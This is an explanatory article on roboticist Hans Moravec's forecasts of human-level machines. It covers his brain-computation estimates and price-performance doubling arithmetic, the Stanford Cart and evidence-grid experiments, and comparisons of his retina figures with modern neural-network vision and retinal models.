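# Hans Moravec's forecasts of human-level robots from the growth of computer power

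## Hans Moravec and the dating of intelligent machines by computer power

Hans Moravec is an Austrian-born Canadian roboticist who, from the 1970s into the 2000s, forecast when machines would match human beings. He estimated how much computing the human brain does and how quickly the price of computing would fall, then worked out when a computer as powerful as a brain would become affordable. In his first essays, he expected such machines in the mid-1980s; by 1999, he expected them around 2040. Each date depends on a few estimates, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the date.

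Moravec was born in the town of Kautzen in 1948, grew up in Montreal, and at age ten built his first robot from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. According to his curriculum vitae, *Hans P. Moravec*, he was a research assistant and doctoral student at Stanford University's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory from 1971 to 1980. His advisers were Tom Binford and John McCarthy, a founder of the field. His thesis robot, the Stanford Cart, took about five hours to get through an obstacle course. He then moved to Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute in Pittsburgh, where he directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory until 2005. In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, which makes camera-guided industrial vehicles. He wrote two books for general readers, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). He gives the numerical argument more compactly in the paper *When will computer hardware match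 the human brain?* (1998) and the *Scientific American* article *Rise of the Robots* (December 1999).

The idea came from Moravec's frustration with his laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s he was working on simple stereoscopic vision, in which a program judges distance by comparing pictures taken from different positions. The PDP-10 was far too slow to do even that in real time, and such vision is only a small part of what a nervous system does. He concluded that AI needed vastly faster machines with much more memory. In May 1976 he made the case in a memo, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, which put the shortfall at a factor of about a million.

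Moravec's adviser, McCarthy, disagreed. McCarthy had started the Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, according to a passage of *Mind Children* quoted in a review of past AI forecasts by Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organization. He thought existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked theory, joking that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. But he allowed that the shortest path might well include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted.

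This disagreement determines whether anyone can calculate a date. If machines mainly lack speed, a forecaster can extrapolate from decades of computer prices, but no similar data can predict when new Einsteins will appear.

### Instructions, prices and doubling times

Moravec usually measures computing speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a very basic task, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result in memory. The PDP-10 ran at roughly 1 MIPS. An Apple laptop that cost $1,600 in 1999 ran at more than 500 MIPS, and Moravec estimated that year that the human brain ran at 100 million. In some essays he uses operations per second (ops) instead. One MIPS is a million ops, so 100 million MIPS is 100 trillion ops.

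Engineers now more often use the FLOP, one arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s, the number of these steps a machine does per second. Instructions and FLOPs measure somewhat different work, so one can be converted into the other only roughly.

MIPS is also a flawed measure. *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) contains objections from the economist Robin Hanson and other readers, with Moravec's replies. In it, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg pointed out that a machine's rating depends heavily on the test program and the processor's design, since one design may need several instructions for what another does in one. The unit works for similar programs on similar machines but becomes doubtful when the systems are very different, as a computer and a brain surely are. Sandberg nonetheless thought it would have to do, since the estimates were probably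 good only to the nearest factor of ten anyway. Moravec replied that he used MIPS as "a convenient common notation" and took his figures for recent machines from standard test suites, which usually agreed to within a factor of two.

Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys. In *Power and Presence*, a summary of one chapter of *Robot*, Moravec (1998) wrote that price-performance doubled every two years from the 1950s through the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s.

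With a doubling time in hand, a gap in power becomes a number of years. Suppose that an affordable computer runs at 100 MIPS and that the job needs 100 million MIPS, a gap of a factor of a million. Twenty doublings multiply a quantity by 1,048,576, which is near enough. If price-performance doubles every year, the wait is 20 years, and Moravec worked through just this case for his commentators. With a doubling time of 18 months the wait is 30 years, and with two years it is 40. The rule is

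years to wait = log₂(gap) × doubling time.

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the computing power required, so even a large error in that estimate moves the date relatively little. If the brain needs ten times as much computing as Moravec thought, the date slips by about 3.3 doublings, which is a little over three years at his fastest rate and under seven at his slowest. An error in the doubling time matters more because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait.

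### From a vision program to a date

The procedure has six steps. Moravec changed the numbers over the years, and in the 1970s he also relied on other comparisons, but the outline stayed much the same. The figures here come from the 1998 paper.

1. Measure how much computation a perceptual task takes. Moravec used the detection of edges and motion in video images, which cost his robot vision programs about 100 instructions per detection.
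2. Match the task to a piece of nervous tissue. The retina at the back of the eye detects edges and motion too, and a computer would need about 1,000 MIPS to keep up with it.
3. Scale from that tissue to the brain. Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS.
4. Project the price of that much computing. He plotted the speed that $1,000 had bought in each period since 1900 and extended the curve.
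5. Choose a price at which people will use such a computer for this purpose. He chose $1,000, on the argument that a machine with human-like performance makes economic sense only when it costs less than a human.
6. Assume that the software follows.

The forecast date depends on the assumed price of the computer. In the 1976 memo, Moravec accepted a computer costing a million dollars. Lowering the price to $1,000 requires a thousand times more computer power per dollar, which adds about ten doublings to the wait even if every other number stays the same.

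Of Moravec's assumptions, the one about software has the least calculation behind it, and he was fairly open about making it. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), a revised version of his 1976 essay, first projects the growth of hardware and then assumes that "software development keeps pace". He expected it to because big computers are a great help in writing programs. His own program for steering a vehicle took several minutes to process each picture and hours to complete a useful run. Many ideas for improving it would have slowed it by another factor of ten or a hundred, so he could not reasonably try them. On this view, slow hardware also holds back software because it limits how many experiments a researcher can do. Moravec compared the situation to early aviation, where people with weak engines struggled to design the perfect wing, while people with strong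 ones got a clumsy machine off the ground and improved it afterward.

He also argued from biology. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, conceded that the timing of the right programs was "a matter of controversy", but noted that evolution had produced moderate intelligence several times, in octopuses, birds and mammals, which suggested to him that it did not depend on improbable leaps. Twenty years later, in his replies to the peer commentary, he argued that evolution had needed at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including failures, to arrive at human intelligence, and that engineers had already covered much of the same ground.

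Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, objected that speed was only one necessary condition and that the machine also needed the proper structure. He recalled that the "fifth generation" AI project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its computers would perform, and that little had come of it. Moravec answered that most AI researchers still underrated scale. A mouse's brain is about a thousand times smaller than a person's, and nobody expects human intelligence from a mouse, yet by his estimate the computers used in AI research had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million. He conceded to Hanson that other bottlenecks would appear if someone handed a few researchers enormous computers overnight. But he maintained that under the conditions of the time, computer power was "the pacing factor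 for AI", meaning that AI would progress about as fast as the hardware allowed.

Moravec's argument also rests on two more basic premises, which he states in *Rise of the Robots*: biological structure and behavior arise entirely from physical law, and a computer can simulate physical law. He thought the evidence favored both but allowed that brilliant people could disagree. If either is wrong, he wrote, people will someday find particular human or animal skills that robots still lack even after their computers have enough power to match a whole brain.

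### Forecasts of hardware and forecasts of machines

Because the software assumption comes last, the procedure yields two forecasts, one for human-equivalent hardware without that assumption and one for a human-level machine with it. Human-equivalent hardware is a computer with enough speed and memory to do the brain's work, whether or not anyone has written the programs. In the 1998 paper, that means 100 million MIPS and about 100 million megabytes. Moravec had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what large groups of neurons accomplish together, which takes far less computing than simulating the neurons one by one. A human-level machine has both the hardware and the software to perform as well as a person.

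Affordable computers might reach 100 million MIPS while nobody knows how to program them to think. Or programmers might find ways to do what neurons do with much less computation, in which case human-level machines would come early, on hardware that Moravec considered too weak. McCarthy's position in 1976 amounts to a belief in this second possibility.

Moravec did not always distinguish between when sufficient hardware would arrive and when intelligent machines would. In the revised 1976 essay, he predicts both after ten years. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) separates them. He expects sufficient hardware in less than fifty years, then discusses software and gives a timetable for successive generations of robots, ending with robots that can reason in 2030–2040. By the end of the decade, he gives a separate date for each. In the 1998 paper, he predicts that cheap machines will have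 the hardware in the 2020s, and in the *Scientific American* article, he predicts a freely moving robot with human intellectual abilities in 2040.

Later readers have sometimes merged Moravec's dates for hardware with his dates for intelligent machines again. In Yudkowsky's (2021) *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a critical essay written partly as invented dialogue, an imaginary Moravec of 1988 announces that *Mind Children* projects "strong AI" for about 2010. The book's date close to 2010 is for a $10 million supercomputer with the power of a brain, which it expects before that year, with a $1,000 personal computer of the same power following by 2030. The publisher's description of the book gives "within forty years", or about 2028, for human equivalence in machines. 2010 was wrong as a date for intelligent machines, but judging it as a date for hardware requires checking what supercomputers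 could do in 2010 and what they cost.

Moravec also expected robots to be commercially useful long before they had anything like human brainpower. Around 2003, in headlines on his home page, *Hans Moravec*, he promised mass-market utility robots before 2010 and fully intelligent robots before 2050. The utility-robot forecast should be scored separately, because the robots' failure to appear on time would not by itself be strong evidence against the brain estimate.

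Between 1976 and 1999, Moravec moved his date for human-level machines from about 1986 to about 2040. By his own account, he at first counted on a crash program like the Apollo moon project, then on a supercomputer, and finally only on cheap computers, while his estimate of the brain's power rose from one trillion operations per second to a hundred trillion.

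## Measuring how much computation a seeing robot needs

To estimate the brain's computing power, Moravec first needed to know how much computing power a computer needs to do some small part of the brain's work. He got his figures from robots that he and his colleagues programmed over about 25 years. The first was the Stanford Cart, an electric vehicle the size of a card table. Stanford's mechanical engineers had built it in the early 1960s to study how someone on Earth might steer a vehicle on the Moon, and the AI laboratory later took it over. The Cart carried a television camera and a radio, while a mainframe elsewhere in the building did all the computing.

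Rod Schmidt, a graduate student, wrote a program that occasionally managed to drive the Cart slowly along a wide white line. Moravec recalls in his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), that even this simple program taxed the laboratory's PDP-6 computer. He then wrote a program that steered straight down a road by tracking points on the horizon and took at most 15 seconds to compute each move.

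Avoiding obstacles was much harder because the program had to work out where things were in three dimensions. Moravec first tried comparing pictures the camera took as the Cart rolled forward, but the calculation gave a wrong answer 10 to 20% of the time, which was too often for a trip of tens of moves. Around then he was keeping small lizards and noticed that they swayed their heads from side to side before pouncing on a fly. He mounted the Cart's camera on a motorized slider so that it could also move from side to side.

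### How the Cart found its way

At each stop, the camera took nine pictures as it slid along a 50-centimeter track. In one of them, Moravec's program picked out about 30 features, small patches that it could probably find again in the other pictures. Corners work well as features because they look different from the patches around them, while a patch of blank wall looks just like the patch beside it and a straight edge looks the same along its whole length. To find corners, the program measured how much the brightness of neighboring pixels varied in four directions and scored each patch by the smallest of the four results. It kept the patches that scored highest in their neighborhoods, which also spread the features across the picture. Choosing the features took about 75 milliseconds on a KL-10, the laboratory's newer mainframe.

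The program then searched for the same patches in the other pictures. When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift more in the image than distant ones do. This effect is called parallax, and for a sideways movement it gives the distance directly:

distance = focal length × camera movement ÷ shift in the image,

where the focal length and the shift are both in pixels. An object that shifts half as much is twice as far away. Two pictures are enough in principle, but then one bad match puts a feature in the wrong place. Nine pictures make 36 pairs, so a bad match usually disagrees with the others.

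Next, the program added the features to its map, planned a path that kept well clear of them and drove the Cart about a meter. The Cart followed commands only roughly, so after each move the program took nine new pictures, looked for the old features in them and worked out from their change in position how far the Cart had actually gone. Moravec acknowledged that the program could plan a path straight through an obstacle if it had chosen no features on it.

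### The trial runs

The Cart took 10 to 15 minutes to travel each meter, even when few other people were using the KL-10. A worthwhile obstacle course was at least 15 meters long and took three to five hours, and the battery for the Cart's video system lasted five hours at most. The computer was free enough only from 2 to 6 a.m. on some days, and on some weekend mornings. Moravec had the complete system working just two weeks before the laboratory moved out of its building. He spent the first week fixing bugs, which left one week for serious trials.

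Moravec reports three full runs of about 20 meters each and two false starts. On the first indoor run, the Cart steered around a chair, a large cardboard icosahedron and a cardboard tree, then met a cluttered wall after about 16 meters and backed up several times looking for a way around. On the second, it got around one row of obstacles and lined itself up with a narrow gap in the next, but the battery was running down and the computer was getting busy, so Moravec had to stop the run before the Cart went through. The two false starts used nearly the same layout. Both times, the program missed a cardboard tree and planned a path into it.

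The outdoor run went worse. The program kept underestimating how far the Cart had moved, so it mapped the same obstacles twice, in different places, and marked a clear path as blocked. Moravec restarted it to erase the map. The restarted program failed to detect an icosahedron four meters ahead, and the Cart hit it. After he moved the icosahedron aside by hand, the Cart continued and narrowly passed a cardboard tree.

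More computer power alone would not have fixed these failures. The program never missed a chair, but it missed the plain white cardboard shapes about half the time because they had few corners to track. In every collision, it had correctly located a few features on the obstacle, then discarded them because it could not match them after the next move. It also did not use its prediction of each move when deciding which matches to accept. Moravec wrote that this "may be considered a trivial bug" in retrospect. When he corrected it and reran the program on the outdoor pictures, nearly all the position errors disappeared. He had no room in the new building to test the change on the Cart.

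Slowness did contribute, however. Outdoors, shadows moved by up to half a meter between stops, and the program tended to track their sharp edges. Slowness also made such faults hard to find. In 1978 Moravec often needed tens of pictures to tell whether a change to the program had helped. Some improvements were too slow to try, including taking pictures more often than every two feet, which required very little new programming and which he was almost certain would help.

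The Cart gives a first, rough estimate of how much computation three-dimensional vision needs. Moravec rated the KL-10 at 1 MIPS, so 10 to 15 minutes of computing per meter comes to 600 to 900 million instructions. Les Earnest, who helped run the Stanford laboratory, put the same machine at about 2.5 MIPS in Earnest (2005), *Stanford Cart*, which makes the estimate 2.5 times as high. Moravec found that about a third of the time went on getting usable pictures out of a poor digitizer rather than on vision, and thought that better equipment and tighter code might make the whole system five times as fast.

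### Evidence grids

At Carnegie Mellon, Moravec turned to sonar, which measures distance by timing an echo. Polaroid made a cheap sonar sensor for focusing cameras, but its beam was 30 degrees wide, so a reading could show that something was two meters away but not where it was along a broad arc.

In 1983 Moravec's group addressed this problem with the evidence grid, a map that divides space into cells and stores the accumulated evidence that each is empty or occupied. An echo from two meters away is evidence that the cells closer than that are empty, and weaker evidence that any particular cell on the arc at two meters is occupied. As the robot moves, readings from other positions overlap and narrow down where the object is. Moravec and Elfes (1985), in *High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar*, tested the method on a robot called Neptune and found that it worked well in cluttered surroundings.

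In the later versions, each cell holds the logarithm of the odds that it is occupied, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability. The value is zero when p is one half. If the readings are independent, the program can combine them by addition, which computers do quickly. If one reading makes a cell four times as likely to be occupied as empty, a second, equally strong reading raises the odds to 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%.

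Smooth walls caused the method's first failure because they deflect sound much as mirrors deflect light. The group then had a program learn from examples how much evidence each kind of reading should contribute. *2D sonar occupancy grid* (Moravec 1998) describes a 1990 test in which a robot took 624 readings along an eight-meter hallway. The trained program produced a good map even though more than half of the readings were missing or too long.

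Two-dimensional grids needed little computing power and were fairly reliable. Robots using them failed about once every 1,000 meters on a 20-MIPS computer, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Fast, good 2D navigation (20 MIPS)*. The Cart did much worse, getting confused about every 20 meters according to the university's *Slow, risky 3D navigation (1 MIPS)*, or about every 100 meters according to *Robust Navigation by Probabilistic Volumetric Sensing*, a 1999 funding proposal from Moravec's group. The proposal's figure for two-dimensional grids is also higher, at 50 MIPS rather than 20.

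A flat grid merges everything above the same patch of floor, so it cannot distinguish an overhanging tabletop from the space beneath it. Adding height takes much more computation. A typical flat grid had 64 by 64 cells, or 4,096, while the three-dimensional grid that Moravec later used had 256 by 256 by 64, or about 4.2 million. He expected the computation to grow about a thousandfold as well, and looked for a supercomputer.

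### A supercomputer and a hundredfold saving

From October 1991 to August 1992, Moravec spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, which made highly parallel computers. He used the company's CM-2 Connection Machine, in a version with 4,096 small processors linked in a grid. Moravec told Hanson that he tried about half a dozen ways of fitting his mapping program to it. The program had to keep lining up two grids in different positions, one for the map and one for the incoming evidence, and the processors spent so much time passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work. The workstation on his desk gave 20 MIPS, and two of them would have been as fast as the CM-2, much cheaper and easier to program.

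The sabbatical led to faster software instead. In seven months of intense programming, Moravec made the three-dimensional program about a hundred times faster than he had expected, fast enough for an ordinary workstation. *Robot Spatial Perception by Stereoscopic Vision and 3D Evidence Grids* (Moravec, 1996) explains where most of the speedup came from. The evidence from nearly any sensor is symmetrical around its line of sight, so the program could store each pattern as a flat slice and sweep it around that line, using a table of positions that it calculated once and reused. A straightforward method would easily have taken ten times as much computation. Updating only the cone of cells that a reading affects, rather than the whole box around it, made the program another four times faster. A better compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, contributed a factor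 of 2.5, bringing the combined speedup to 100.

This is a problem for a forecaster who estimates how much computation perception needs by measuring existing programs. If Moravec had estimated the computation needed for three-dimensional mapping in 1991, his figure would have been 100 times too high by the following summer. A factor of 100 is about 6.6 doublings of computer power, or ten years of hardware progress at one doubling every 18 months.

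In 1996, at Daimler-Benz's research laboratory in Berlin, Moravec added stereoscopic vision to the program. He carried a pair of cameras on a tripod around one end of an office and took 20 pairs of pictures at points about 50 centimeters apart. The program found around 2,500 features in each pair, compared with the Cart's 30. Where a feature had several plausible matches, the program entered evidence for each one, weighted by its probability, and relied on later pictures to resolve the ambiguity. The resulting map covered 6 by 6 by 2 meters and looked like a dollhouse, with detail as fine as the curve of a chair's armrests.

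Moravec reports that the new program took between 1.9 and 3.7 seconds to process each pair of pictures on a 100-MIPS workstation, or 190 to 370 million instructions. That is fewer than the Cart used per meter, for about 80 times as many features. Even excluding the Cart's digitizing time, the new program used roughly a hundredth as many instructions per feature, although the Cart's total also included path planning.

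### The ladder of vision tasks

The 1998 paper arranges this experience, and other people's, into ascending levels. The wording of the evidence matters because only some levels describe robots working at normal speed.

| Computer speed | What a vision program can do | Evidence in Moravec |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background | Thirty years of computer vision research |
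| 10 MIPS | Follow complex gray patches | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features such as roads | Long trips by Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings | Several stereoscopic programs, including his own |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |

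The lower three rungs are based on machines that moved while they computed. Schmidt's line follower belongs on the lowest, though it worked only occasionally. The road-following rung has the best record behind it. According to Moravec (1998), *Five CMU Navlabs*, successive Navlabs went from 1 to 100 MIPS between 1986 and 1996, and their trips grew from 10 meters to 5,000 kilometers. On the best-known trip, a 1995 drive across the United States, the computer steered about 98% of the way while people worked the pedals.

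Moravec's figure of 1,000 MIPS was an extrapolation, because he had made his office map from pictures taken by hand and processed at 100 MIPS. Daimler-Benz later used the program to drive a robot around office corridors, but in the 1999 proposal Moravec's group was still asking for money to make it reliable. The extrapolation held up. *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) reports that 1,000-MIPS computers, by then common, could process more than one stereoscopic view per second, enough for slow indoor travel. The Cart's numbers roughly agree, since its 600 to 900 million instructions per meter would take less than a second at 1,000 MIPS.

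The top rung, 10,000 MIPS, is scaled up entirely from a slow run that took an hour at 10 MIPS. That hour is 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000-MIPS computer executes in 3.6 seconds. The arithmetic is fine, since the same program gives the same answer on the same picture at any speed. But an hour-long test on a still scene is little evidence of how often the program fails when a robot has to act on its answers all day. One look every 3.6 seconds is also not much like human sight. Moravec had no data above this rung. He wrote that research careers were too short, and computer memories too small, for much more elaborate experiments.

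### The ladder against learned vision

Programmers now make most vision software by training neural networks rather than writing it by hand. These networks are programs containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training process sets from examples. Running a network consists mostly of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results, so the operations needed per picture are easy to count. The comparisons below count each multiplication and each addition as one instruction. They exclude training, which takes far more computation, and are accurate only to within a factor of a few.

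Road following allows the fairest comparison. In 2016 NVIDIA published a network, later named PilotNet, that turned camera pictures directly into steering commands. It had about 27 million connections, each needing one multiplication and one addition per picture, and it processed 30 pictures a second:

27 million × 2 × 30 = 1.62 billion operations per second, or about 1,600 MIPS.

That is 16 times Moravec's figure. On a typical drive near NVIDIA's New Jersey office, the network steered about 98% of the time, similar to the Navlab's share in 1995, but the route included local roads as well as highways.

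A common choice for finding objects is YOLO11, a family of networks from 2024 that draw boxes around everyday things and name them. The smallest version needs about 6.5 billion operations per picture and the largest about 195 billion. Moravec's estimate of 36 billion instructions falls between them, which is good for a guess from 1998. The tasks are not identical, since YOLO11 recognizes 80 kinds of object but does not work out their positions in three dimensions, which a robot arm needs. To keep up with video at 30 pictures a second, the smallest version needs about 195,000 MIPS, roughly 20 times the rung, and the largest needs nearly 6 million, almost 600 times the rung.

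The gap between Moravec's estimate and the computation a modern program uses is largest for three-dimensional awareness. The small version of Depth Anything V2, also from 2024, estimates the relative distance of every point in a single picture. It divides a picture 518 pixels square into 1,369 patches and passes them through a network of about 22 million weights. Applying the weights to every patch takes about 60 billion operations, and comparing the patches with one another takes about 35 billion more. The total, roughly 95 billion per picture, is about 250 to 500 times what Moravec's program used on a stereoscopic pair. Processing 30 pictures a second takes nearly 3 million MIPS, compared with 1,000 MIPS for this rung.

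Part of the difference is that the network does a harder job. It needs only one picture, and it gives distances for blank surfaces, which the Cart could not measure. The network also probably wastes some computation. In 2014 the image classifier VGG-16 used about 15.3 billion multiply-and-add steps per picture. Three years later, Google's MobileNet came within a percentage point of its accuracy using 569 million, 27 times fewer. As with Moravec's grid code, optimizing learned programs greatly reduces the computation they need.

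The amount of computation a working program uses is therefore an upper limit on what its task requires. Moravec's programs showed that a robot could map an office with a few hundred million instructions per look, and that still holds. They could not show how much computation a robot would need to see as well as a person does, because nobody knew how to write a program that could do that at any speed. On a KL-10 a thousand times faster, the Cart's program would have taken less than a second but still missed the same white cardboard.

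Moravec partly anticipated this. He wrote in 1998 that by 100 MIPS, vision programs had so many parameters that learning adjusted them better than "overburdened programmers" could, and he expected learning to matter more as computers grew. Yet he estimated the computing power needed for the top two rungs from programs that people had largely written by hand. If his figure for the brain were too low by a factor of 100 for the same reason, his dates would slip by 6.6 doublings, or about seven years at his fastest rate. However, he based that figure on the retina's detection of edges and motion, which programmers knew how to code by hand, rather than on the top of the ladder.

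## Converting the retina into instructions per second

The retina is a paper-thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them on to about a million ganglion cells. The long fibers of the ganglion cells form the optic nerve, which carries all the eye's signals to the brain. Horizontal and amacrine cells link neighboring parts of the retina, so light on one patch affects the signals from the patches around it.

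Because of these sideways links, many ganglion cells respond more to differences in light than to overall brightness. A blank wall produces little response, while the edge of a door or a passing hand produces a strong one. Vision programs can find edges similarly, by subtracting the average brightness of the surrounding pixels from each pixel's brightness.

Moravec needed a piece of nervous tissue whose function he could compare with a computer program's. He chose the retina, which researchers can study even in living animals because it lies at the edge of the nervous system. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister, a neurobiologist at Caltech, gives further reasons why it is probably the best understood part of the brain. An experimenter controls exactly what enters the retina and knows that the signals leaving it are the ones that matter, whereas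 someone recording from the hippocampus, deep in the brain, cannot tell which features of the signals matter. Moravec admitted in the 1998 peer commentary that the retina was atypical, and said he would have used another structure if he had known of convincing computer equivalents for one.

### The 1998 calculation and the 1976 version

In the 1998 paper, Moravec treats each of the million ganglion cells as detecting an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, ten times a second. At about 100 instructions per detection, that comes to

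1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

In 1976 Moravec had tried to estimate the computing done by the whole visual system. He assumed that the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, computes as intensively as the retina. He pictured it as a stack of layers, each applying one simple operation to a million-pixel image. He estimated that the cortex was a thousand times as thick as the neurons needed for one operation, which gave 1,000 layers. At ten images a second, the visual system would perform 10,000 of these whole-image operations a second.

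A tightly written PDP-10 program that subtracted the local average took at least 10 seconds on an image of 256 by 256 pixels. A million-pixel image is about 16 times as large, so it would take 160 seconds. The computer therefore fell short of the retina by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec cut this to 100,000 because a general-purpose computer doesn't need to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

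Moravec's two estimates nearly agree on how many instructions a simple operation takes. At roughly a million instructions per second, 160 seconds of PDP-10 time is 160 instructions per pixel, and 22 years later Moravec used 100 per detection. By the 1976 figures, a single layer processing ten images a second would need 1,600 MIPS, close to the later estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina. Most of the uncertainty in 1976 came from the 1,000 layers and the tenfold discount, neither of which Moravec had measurements for. The later estimate needed neither because it covered only the retina, but he then had to scale up from the retina to the brain.

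### Matching the output without simulating the neurons

The retina has about 100 million neurons, so 1,000 MIPS allows each of them ten instructions per second. That is far too few to simulate a neuron, but Moravec explains in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998) that he meant to match only the combined work of groups of about a thousand neurons.

The two approaches can give very different numbers even for a machine that people understand completely. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on the brain's computing power, written for Open Philanthropy, gives the example of the V100, a computer chip with about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked might count one operation per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 200,000 times less.

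In the peer commentary on the 1998 paper, another reader, Paul Hughes, argued that Moravec had overlooked microtubules, tiny protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. If they took part in the brain's computation, he argued, treating a neuron as a simple on/off switch would underestimate the computing power required by a factor of at least 100.

Moravec replied that his comparison started with the whole retina and made no assumption about single neurons. If microtubules help a ganglion cell detect an edge, their contribution is already present in the signal the cell sends, and a program only has to produce an equivalent signal. He wrote that the method would therefore cover all the relevant mechanisms "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects". Włodzisław Duch also answered Hughes on the biology. He saw no evidence that microtubules compute anything, and noted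 that they occur in all cells with a nucleus, not just neurons.

Moravec's reply is sound for the retina, and later research on how the retina responds to a missing flash gives it some support. When a regular series of flashes stops, some ganglion cells fire at about the time the next flash was due. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) describes a neural network that reproduced this response. The researchers who built the network suggested, based on how it worked, that the response came from several types of bipolar cell acting on the same ganglion cell. Later work showed that the key component was an amacrine cell whose inhibitory effect weakens with repeated use. Virgili and Marre treat this as a warning against inferring the retina's mechanisms from a network that reproduces its responses. It also means that a program can do what the retina does without copying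 how the retina does it, and Moravec's argument depends only on that.

But noticing a missing flash is neither edge detection nor motion detection, so Moravec's count of what the retina does was incomplete.

### What else the retina signals

Researchers have found many other computations in the retina. Carlsmith's list includes anticipating where a moving object will be and suppressing vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. Some ganglion cells in mice respond to looming objects (Azeglio, Calbiague Garcia and colleagues, 2025, *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina*).

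The retina also has many more types of cell than the 1998 calculation suggests. Moravec mentions five kinds of neuron. These are still the accepted broad classes, but *Eyewire II* (Ströh, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of types within them at around 130 in most mammals. Virgili and Marre give at least 32 types of ganglion cell alone for the mouse, and 23 to 32 for the macaque.

These types also differ in timing. Kling, Brackbill and colleagues (2025), in *Cell-type specific repertoire of responses to natural scenes*, showed 10,000 photographs to pieces of macaque retina for a tenth of a second each and recorded from 12 types of ganglion cell. Each type had its own typical delay and duration of firing, and some pairs had no responses in common on these measures. The optic nerve therefore carries many differently timed versions of a scene, a much richer signal than ten still pictures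 a second.

However, more cell types do not necessarily mean more computation. A programmer would have to write more routines, but the amount of computation depends on how many cells use each routine and how many instructions it takes to run. The fovea, the central part of the retina that we use to see fine detail, is fairly uniform. Kim, Packer and colleagues (2025) mapped a small piece of it in *Connectome of a human foveal retina*. Of the 599 ganglion cells in that piece, 536 were midget cells, and three types made up almost 96%.

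The mix of cell types is more varied elsewhere. Kling and colleagues write that the less common types supply about a third of the fibers in the primate optic nerve. If those cells each needed ten times as many instructions as Moravec allowed, the retina would need 4,000 MIPS, four times his figure. The total would rise a hundredfold only if each of them needed about 300 times as many instructions as an ordinary detection.

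### Frame rate and instructions per detection

Moravec chose ten images a second because people cannot tell separate frames apart at a faster rate. As Carlsmith points out, Moravec acknowledged in 1988 that people can still see flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Models of the retina usually use shorter time steps. One from Stephen Baccus's laboratory at Stanford uses steps of 10 milliseconds, or 100 per second. A program that repeated all of Moravec's detections at that rate would need 10,000 MIPS.

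The figure of 100 instructions per detection depends on the programmer's skill. In 1976 Moravec estimated that the same operations would need 10 to 100 times as much computing in interpreted Lisp, a convenient but slow programming language. His estimate for well-written code was also less definite by 2003, when *Robots, After All* gave "a few hundred" instructions per detection. The paper still puts the retina at "over 1,000 MIPS", but at 300 instructions per detection it would need 3,000 MIPS.

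More basically, one simple operation may not capture what a ganglion cell does. The standard simple model applies a single filter to the image and ignores any result below a threshold. According to Virgili and Marre, such models often work for artificial patterns such as flickering checkerboards but fail on natural scenes, in primates as well as in other animals. Models of the response to a briefly shown photograph commonly use two layers of filters, and natural movies seem to require at least three. Three layers need not triple the computation, because many ganglion cells can share the results of the earlier layers.

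### What learned models cost to run

Neuroscientists can now train a neural network to predict the firing of ganglion cells from the retina's visual input. Counting the network's operations gives a second way to estimate how much computation the retina does. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020) sets out the arithmetic for the Stanford model.

The network takes in a patch of 50 by 50 pixels over 40 time steps. In its first layer, 10,368 units each apply a filter that covers 15 by 15 pixels in all 40 time steps, which takes 9,000 multiplications and about as many additions. The whole layer therefore takes 187 million operations. The second layer adds 10.5 million, and the final calculation, which gives the prediction for one ganglion cell, adds about 11,000. The network repeats all this 100 times a second, for a total of about 20 billion FLOP/s.

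Each additional cell adds little computation because the cells share the network's first two layers. Together, 2,500 cells take 22.4 billion FLOP/s, or about 9 million per cell. A million ganglion cells at the same rate would need 9 trillion FLOP/s. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, that is 9 million MIPS, or 9,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith also considers a 2017 network by Batty and colleagues, which predicts the firing of primate ganglion cells in steps of less than a millisecond. If every cell needed its own copy of this network, the retina would take about 100 million MIPS, as much as Moravec allowed for the entire brain.

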